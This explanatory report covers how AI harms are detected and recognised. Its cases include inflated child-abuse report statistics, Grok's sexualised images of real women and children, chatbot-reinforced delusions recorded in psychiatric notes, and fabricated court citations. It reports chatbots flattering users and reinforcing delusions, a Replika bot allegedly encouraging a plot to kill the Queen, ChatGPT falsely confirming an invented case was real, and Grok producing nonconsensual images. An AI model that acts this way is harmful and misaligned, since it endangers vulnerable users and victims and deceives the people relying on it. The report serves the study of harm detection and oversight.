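Users who mean no harm can also be satisfied with a harmful response. A lawyer may be pleased with a list of court decisions that a chatbot invented, until opposing counsel tries to look them up. Someone who is becoming psychotic may trust the chatbot more than their own family. In such cases, third parties often notice the damage first, and their records include information that chat logs don't.

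### How training data inflated a count of abuse reports

US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and makes the reports available to the police. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

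Most of the last increase came from Amazon's checks of training data, not from people using AI to abuse children. Amazon filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning images and videos from the public web that it planned to use for training. Its software compared the files with a database of known abuse material using hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from a file. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

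Most of the files were not abuse material. Amazon had set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing any. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 detections, or about one for every 250 false alarms, and that it had retracted the rest. Amazon reported scanning billions of files in its annual transparency report. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the harmless ones, but abuse material was so rare that nearly every flag was still false.

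NCMEC's breakdown shows how many different things the 2025 total included.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a text prompt to try to make AI abuse material | Over 30,000 |
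| Users making or possessing AI abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |

Scans of training data thus produced about 1.11 million reports in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the 1.43 million increase since 2024. Without them, AI-linked reports still rose almost sixfold, to about 390,000. The research institute Childlight used a similar figure to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. But NCMEC could not determine what role AI played in more than 200,000 of those reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*.

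The public misunderstood NCMEC's count of AI-related reports for six months. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported that the count rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, without separating out Amazon's reports. The New York Times had already published a similar total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies ticked for AI-made images, text prompts and old photographs found in training data. The press release for a US Senate bill repeated the mistake.

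NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material, so Pfefferkorn overcorrected in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in it. The checkbox also missed many real cases. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labeled only about 11,000 that way.

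The most direct evidence of harm is a much smaller number, the more than 275 children whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated abuse material. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. A model's developer might have the prompt and the image, but it would not know about that relationship.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

The UK-based Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) searches the web for abuse material and takes reports from the public. Its analysts assess what they find against legal definitions, so its totals don't include unreviewed matches like Amazon's. They confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives the total for all of 2025 as 4,512.

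Videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that this total depends partly on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports. If analysts discover one busy forum, the count can jump even if the amount of material online hasn't changed.

The IWF is also well placed to notice new types of abuse. In 2025 its analysts found companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images. Members of the public had reached these sites by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media. The sites' customers were unlikely to report them, as were the operators, who had built them for this purpose.

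Children can report images of themselves through Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Many other children never learn that an image exists, or are too ashamed to report it.

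### Counting Grok's images from outside

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so outsiders could sample its output and estimate the total, which is normally impossible without a developer's help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29 and January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, as shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives

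12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

With a sample that large, chance alone would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Its margin of error is roughly 20%, which gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging a person's age.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the total at no less than 1.8 million. That is lower than CCDH's 3 million because it covers only women and, according to heise online's *Analyses*, rests on a conservative reading of the data. CCDH's own figure for women was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so two teams working separately reached nearly the same answer.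 Both totals count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in hundreds of images.

xAI had no need of a sample, because it had the requests themselves. Nonconsensual sexual images were also a recognized harm long before Grok produced them. The outside counts were valuable because they established the scale, which the company had not published.

X's safety account at first put the responsibility on users, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, then opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress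 people in photos. Images that stay in an app are much harder for outsiders to sample, so the restriction on X also made any remaining abuse harder to measure.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An October update from Ofcom (2026) covered the Grok investigation and X's handling of hate and terrorist content. The regulator still had serious concerns about how X handled that content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

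### What psychiatric notes recorded

Clinicians see what happens to a patient after the chat ends, such as a hospital admission or a refusal to take medication. Olsen, Østergaard and colleagues searched almost three years of notes on nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in one Danish region. They looked for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and misspellings of these words, then read the matches. The notes suggested that chatbot use had been harmful for 38 patients, with problems including worsening delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

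The 38 patients are about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400, of everyone whose notes the team searched, including people who had never used a chatbot. If a quarter of the patients used one, the rate among users would be about 0.28%. OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues found a rate at Vanderbilt about a fifth as high as this team's 0.07%, but they counted only psychosis that chatbot use had made worse.

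Like the Vanderbilt count, this one leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots, and it can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm. The keyword search also misses notes that use other words. Linking consenting patients' chats to their medical records would add the conversations missing here and the diagnoses that Moore and colleagues lacked.

### Invented cases and invented bugs

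In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The conversation would have looked like a success until the opposing lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. It had roughly 700 entries by the end of 2025. Each entry is unusually good evidence that something went wrong, because anyone can check whether a cited decision exists. The total has the same weaknesses as a count of complaints when used to measure frequency, and it also leaves out invented citations that lawyers quietly corrected.

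Volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI "slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that did not exist. About one report in 20 identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

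A person can produce such a report with a chatbot in minutes, while several maintainers may each spend an hour showing that it is wrong. If four of them do, 100 false reports take up 400 hours of volunteers' time. The chatbot's user loses almost nothing and may not learn that the report was false.

Later in 2025, though, another researcher used AI tools to find dozens of real defects in curl, and Stenberg praised the work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his 2025 percentages are a poor guide to the reports maintainers receive now. Better reports still create work, because someone has to check and fix each real flaw. A count of AI-written reports would combine these useful reports with the ones that waste maintainers' time.

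### Why developers don't hear about it

A girl depicted in a fake nude has the image but usually doesn't know which model made it, let alone which account or prompt was used. The developer may know all three without knowing that she exists. Similarly, a psychiatric note that mentions "ChatGPT" won't normally include a model version or conversation number. Unless the record of the harm and the developer's log share an identifier, neither side can match them.

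Companies themselves sometimes remove the identifiers. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained information that the police could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. A company representative had told NCMEC that Amazon designed the system not to collect or keep information about the underlying content or the user. Such a design can protect privacy, but here it prevented NCMEC from tracing the images or discovering that nearly all the matches were wrong.

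People can download open models and run them on their own computers, so there may be no operator to report a harm to. Nobody keeps a central log, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. The IWF thinks new open video models may have contributed to the sharp rise in abuse videos in 2025.

The law restricts what outsiders can do with the evidence. A researcher who saved an illegal image, or prompted a model to see whether it would produce one, could be committing a crime. The UK government plans to let designated authorities run such tests, but the IWF notes that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results. Medical confidentiality also generally prevents a psychiatrist from sending a patient's notes or chats to a developer without the patient's consent.

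### Routes that work

NCMEC has a working channel to companies, though it needed help from Congress. In 2025 it found that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked the user information police needed. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, wrote to Grassley that the company had promptly arranged a meeting and, by January 10, 2026, had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details. But the Senate Judiciary Committee says NCMEC had to take the problem to X Corp. before xAI fixed it.

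Grassley publicly questioned eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had made substantive improvements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check matches before it reports them, and its reports include the web address where it found the file. xAI now includes the prompt that produced an image, if there is one. Investigators can use the prompt to learn what the user intended, and the developer can use it to find the wording that got past its safeguards.

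NCMEC also sends information to companies. In 2025 it issued more than 172,000 notices asking them to review or remove material, which came down after 2.6 days on average. By the end of that year it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which can use them to block known images without sharing the images themselves. But a newly generated image isn't on the hash list until someone has found and reviewed it. Removal notices also go to the company hosting the image, which often isn't the one whose model made it.

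Watermarks can partly close that gap. Amazon's own image models put an invisible mark in every picture they generate, and the company offers a tool to detect it, so someone who finds a harmful image can learn where it came from. This works only if the developer adds a watermark, and people who run an open model themselves can often disable it.

When a model invents a court decision, its developer could search stored conversations for the case name, find the exchange that produced it and check whether newer models make the same mistake. For psychiatric harm, clinicians could send a regulator the product's name, the dates of use and a short description without identifying the patient, much as they already report suspected drug reactions. If the patient agreed, clinicians could also attach the relevant part of the chat, which the developer could use to test its models.

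## How long recognition takes

Recognition lag is the time between the first recorded signal of a harm and its adoption as a harm category. For chatbot-reinforced delusions, the lag could be less than six months or almost four years, depending on what counts as the first signal.

### Six stages

We can measure a lag only between events that have dates, and six kinds of event usually do:

1. Someone records a case, in a chat log, a complaint, a medical note or a court file.
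2. Someone describes the harm publicly as a thing that could happen to other people.
3. The developer acknowledges it.
4. Someone estimates its prevalence.
5. The developer adds it to the safety tests that it runs on every new model.
6. It enters a published taxonomy of risks, or a law.

These don't have to happen in order. With delusions, a psychiatrist described the harm before anyone had verified a case.

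OpenAI reached the fifth stage on October 27, 2025, when it added emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies", which include psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for new models. The lag was 176 days measured from Rolling Stone's May 4, 2025 report on users' delusions, about seven months from the strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received that March, and 26 months from the psychiatrist's warning in August 2023.

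An even earlier candidate dates from December 2021, when police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had come to kill the Queen and had discussed his plan with a Replika chatbot, which prosecutors said had encouraged him. Counting from his arrest, the lag was 46 months. But the category of chatbot-reinforced delusions did not exist at the time, so nobody classified the case that way until people later looked for early examples.

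### The delusions case, date by date

| Date | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warns that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis | Expert conjecture |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders get emails from users who think ChatGPT is explaining the mysteries of the universe | Messages from users |
| May 4, 2025 | Rolling Stone reports on a Reddit thread about deluded partners and relatives | Third-party posts, then the press |
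| May 20, 2025 | The OECD's monitor logs an incident | News-based database |
| June 13, 2025 | The New York Times describes Torres and other users | Interviews and transcripts |
| July 26, 2025 | A psychiatric journal accepts a second editorial by Østergaard | Expert review of reported cases |
| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion; a San Francisco psychiatrist reports 12 hospitalized patients | Developer's statement; clinical cases |
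| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI publishes a prevalence estimate and adds the new tests | Deployment data |
| November 2025 | Plaintiffs file seven suits against OpenAI, some alleging delusions | Legal claims |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general demand safeguards against "delusional outputs" | Official letter |
| March 2026 | Moore and colleagues analyze the chat logs of 19 people | Donated conversations |
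| April 2026 | Researchers report a test of five chatbots in simulated psychosis | Controlled test |
| 2026 | Danish and American teams publish counts from psychiatric notes | Health records |

Østergaard had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for some people, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, he wrote that his 2023 concern was "merely based on speculation". Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that his warning drew about 100 views a month until the press began covering cases, and more than 1,300 by June 2025.

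The first widely read account came from a third party. Mind Matters quotes the Rolling Stone story about a 27-year-old teacher whose partner was convinced that ChatGPT "gives him the answers to the universe." He presumably had no complaint, but she read his chats and posted about them under the title "Chatgpt induced psychosis", and other people replied with similar stories about their own families.

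When the March emails arrived, OpenAI already had the conversations that could have shown how often this was happening. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations for signs of psychosis or mania only after it released GPT-5 that August.

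### Where the evidence disagreed

The different kinds of evidence all indicated that such conversations took place, but they conflicted on how many people were at risk, whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and whether chatbots were the cause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. These claims are compatible because the 5% to 15% includes everyone who might be vulnerable, most of whom will never become ill, while OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% includes only people who showed possible signs of illness in one week.

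OpenAI measured its October update in three ways and got different results. In an automated test built from difficult mental health conversations, bad replies fell from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the updated version, an 89% cut. OpenAI estimated a 65% cut in ordinary traffic. Clinicians comparing the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. All three results show improvement, but a reader who saw only the automated test result would think the problem was nearly solved.

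Outside tests were less favorable. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarizes a study in which all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) describes the April 2026 test, in which Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies. The tests used different models and prompts, so good results on one don't contradict poor results on another. Together they suggest that newer OpenAI models improved and that adding a test at one company did little for users of other companies' products.

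Whether chatbots cause delusions remains the least settled question. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" they could, but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) found that young adults at risk of psychosis were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with chatbots. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the chatbots made anyone worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented users.

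Some later studies also repeat earlier evidence. Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* describes a review in The Lancet Psychiatry that drew on media reports. The review adds a psychiatrist's reading, but journalists had already found most of the cases.

### Two harms with different histories

Fake sexual images of real people were recognized as a harm faster. Reddit users began sharing pornographic face-swap videos in late 2017, and reporters described them that December. By 2019, less than two years later, researchers had counted such videos online, and Virginia had extended its law on nonconsensual sexual images to cover them. This recognition did not stop a company from later releasing a product that caused the same harm. Grok was producing sexual images of real people on X in late December 2025, more than six years after the Virginia law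 took effect, and X restricted the feature on January 14, 2026.

Grief over withdrawn companions, by contrast, drew a quick reaction but was recognized slowly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and promised within days to bring GPT-4o back. Rowe and colleagues did not name the grief as a category until 2026, after OpenAI had retired the model for good in February. But OpenAI had seen something similar around 2020, when the companion app Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Counting from the Replika episode, recognition took more than five years.

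### Why it took so long

At first, nobody had a name for what was happening. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the March emails as evidence of "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The people who sent them weren't reporting an illness, and many were delighted with ChatGPT.

The Reddit thread supplied a name, which helped families find one another and gave reporters a search term. But the name also caused problems. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the term as a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, and makes no causal claim. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thought, which most of the press stories don't describe.

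Without a denominator, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the emails reflected a new problem or the usual mail that famous people receive. But it could have compared them with earlier months. Suppose its leaders normally got 20 such emails a month and then got 35. At the usual rate, 35 or more would arrive in only about one month in 700. That increase would be a good reason to search the logs, though it would not show how many users were affected.

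Doubt about the cause is a better excuse for delay, because delusions have long involved new technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. In 2024, a psychiatrist who met a patient obsessed with ChatGPT could reasonably have thought that the patient had a familiar illness and that ChatGPT was the subject of the delusions rather than their cause.

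However, a developer can test a model before settling that question. Østergaard opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be in a state of at least mild mania. The chatbot praised him, helped him write a flirtatious text to a waitress he had met during a family dinner, and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value followed the planets. He concedes that he was trying to prove a point and may have led the chatbot on. Even so, the chat shows that anyone with a free account could check for the behavior without waiting for a study of patients.

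The evidence was also scattered. OpenAI had the emails and the logs, relatives had the chats they found at home, and psychiatrists had the patients. Moderation hid some of it. A June 2025 Futurism story, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, mentions that one AI forum had banned delusional posts about chatbots. The moderators had good reason, but anyone monitoring that forum afterward would have seen fewer warning signs.

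Even within OpenAI, the staff discussing sycophancy and the staff studying emotional attachment were on different teams. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company began to connect their work with the emails and online reports only after the failed April update.

Commercial incentives added to the delay. In A/B tests, users were more likely to come back each day to the version of GPT-4o that became the April update. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it went back to the March version. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at math, science and coding. The rollback therefore left a sycophantic model in place, although it appeared to end the episode. Allan Brooks's delusion began the following month.

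The pressure to increase usage continued after OpenAI recognized the harm. In October 2025, the month it announced the new tests, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Still, OpenAI released a less flattering model that many customers disliked.

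### Does a long lag prove negligence?

When the 2023 editorial was published, there were no verified cases, and it was one of a great many predictions about what chatbots would do to people. Nobody keeps a complete list of the predictions that did not come true. With hindsight, it is easy to overlook that context and conclude that OpenAI ignored a clear warning.

OpenAI has feared some harms that later evidence did not support. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their access ended. This helped prompt a study with MIT, which did not bear out the concern that voice would make users more emotionally attached.

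Suppose experts published 200 specific warnings about chatbots in 2023 and 10 proved correct. Someone who collects only those 10 will think that companies ignore reliable advice, although any one warning had a 5% chance of being right. A company could not have redesigned its product in response to all 200, but it might have run a quick test for each. At $20,000 a test, that would cost $4 million, or $400,000 for each real harm found, which is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. A 26-month lag therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should have changed ChatGPT in 2023, but it suggests that the company should have had a routine for checking such warnings.

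In hindsight, a warning can also seem to cover more than its author meant. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested the company's technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. Those tests are strong evidence that OpenAI knew its models could harm vulnerable people, but they were not a warning about delusions. Psychiatric Times (2025) more broadly accused OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT in 2022 without the extensive stress testing it needed. More testing would probably have helped, but the testers would still have had to think of simulating a long conversation with a user who was losing touch with reality.

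The criticism is much stronger for the spring of 2025. By the end of April, OpenAI had the emails, its own staff's concerns about sycophancy and a public failure that showed the effects of flattery. Researchers had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Searching a sample of conversations for delusions would have been a modest step, and OpenAI published the results of such a search six months later.

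A fairer way to judge companies would be to record warnings as they appear, with the date, the predicted harm and what would count as confirmation, and then check them all after a fixed period. This would show how often each kind of source was right and how many false alarms a company would have to investigate to catch one real harm.

### Incident databases

Two public databases are meant to record AI harms that have already happened. One of them, the AI Incident Database, covers any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to include. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of those submissions, so coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

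The OECD's automated monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. It held 14,530 entries at the time of the same count, about ten times as many.

Both databases recorded the delusions case, but only after the press had reported it. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) is dated 16 days after the Rolling Stone story and cites it along with Reddit posts. That was five months before OpenAI's first estimate, so a regulator who checked the monitor regularly could have started asking questions in May. The entry described the harm as established and directly caused by ChatGPT, but it relied on testimonies and expert comments, so a regulator would have needed to treat it as a signal rather than proof.

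The monitor then recorded the same type of harm repeatedly. That August, after the San Francisco psychiatrist's report, it added OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025). In May 2026 it added OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), which describes delusions, hospitalizations and family breakdowns much like those reported a year before. This happens partly because the software groups articles within a four-day window, so a later story about an old event can be recorded as a new incident.

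The editors of the AI Incident Database combined four press reports of the delusions into one entry, which names Torres and several others. But they gave a separate entry to Jacob Irwin, whom ChatGPT had told that he could bend time, according to the database. Irwin was later one of the seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI that November, so adding the database's entries to the lawsuits would count him twice.

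These databases could shorten the time between a news story and an official response, but they can do little to shorten the time before the story. Mengesha and colleagues note that before a harm can enter a database, someone must detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. In the delusions case, most of the delay came at those steps.

### Reporting laws

A legal duty to report could make a company disclose evidence that only it has. The EU and California have both created such duties, with very different thresholds.

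| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or disrupted infrastructure | Originally due in August 2026; EU lawmakers moved to delay it to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | Applies since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
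| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Once a year | Reports start in July 2027 |

Article 73 would not have covered the delusions case, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Under Article 55, a user's hospitalization for psychosis could qualify as a serious incident. The definition includes serious harm to a person's health, caused directly or indirectly, and the voluntary code counts mental health as part of health.

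But the duty did not cover the March emails, which arrived five months before it began. GPT-4o was already on the market by then, so OpenAI had until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A similar case involving GPT-5, released five days after the duty took effect, could require a report, but the code's reporting period starts only once the company knows that its model was involved. OpenAI could dispute that for a long time if the patient had been ill before. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

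SB 53 would not have covered the case. Under that law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons or cyberattacks. Hundreds of people becoming delusional in separate conversations over several months is not a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly limited to the largest harms. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents.

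SB 243 is more relevant because it concerns companion chatbots and ordinary users. But its reports cover suicide and self-harm, which were already recognized categories of harm. A user who believes he has broken the world's encryption might never trigger a crisis referral, so the reports wouldn't count him.

Drug makers have a lower threshold, since they must forward reports of suspected side effects without proof that the drug caused them. A similar rule for chatbots would have covered letters from worried relatives, and perhaps Brooks's repeated messages to OpenAI's support staff. It probably would not have covered the emails of March 2025, since most of the senders thought something wonderful had happened. To catch those, OpenAI would have had to investigate unexplained changes in its users' behavior before anyone called them a harm. The EU's rules come nearest to requiring this, because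 they also oblige developers of the most powerful models to monitor those models after release. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the rules don't specify how to analyze the findings.
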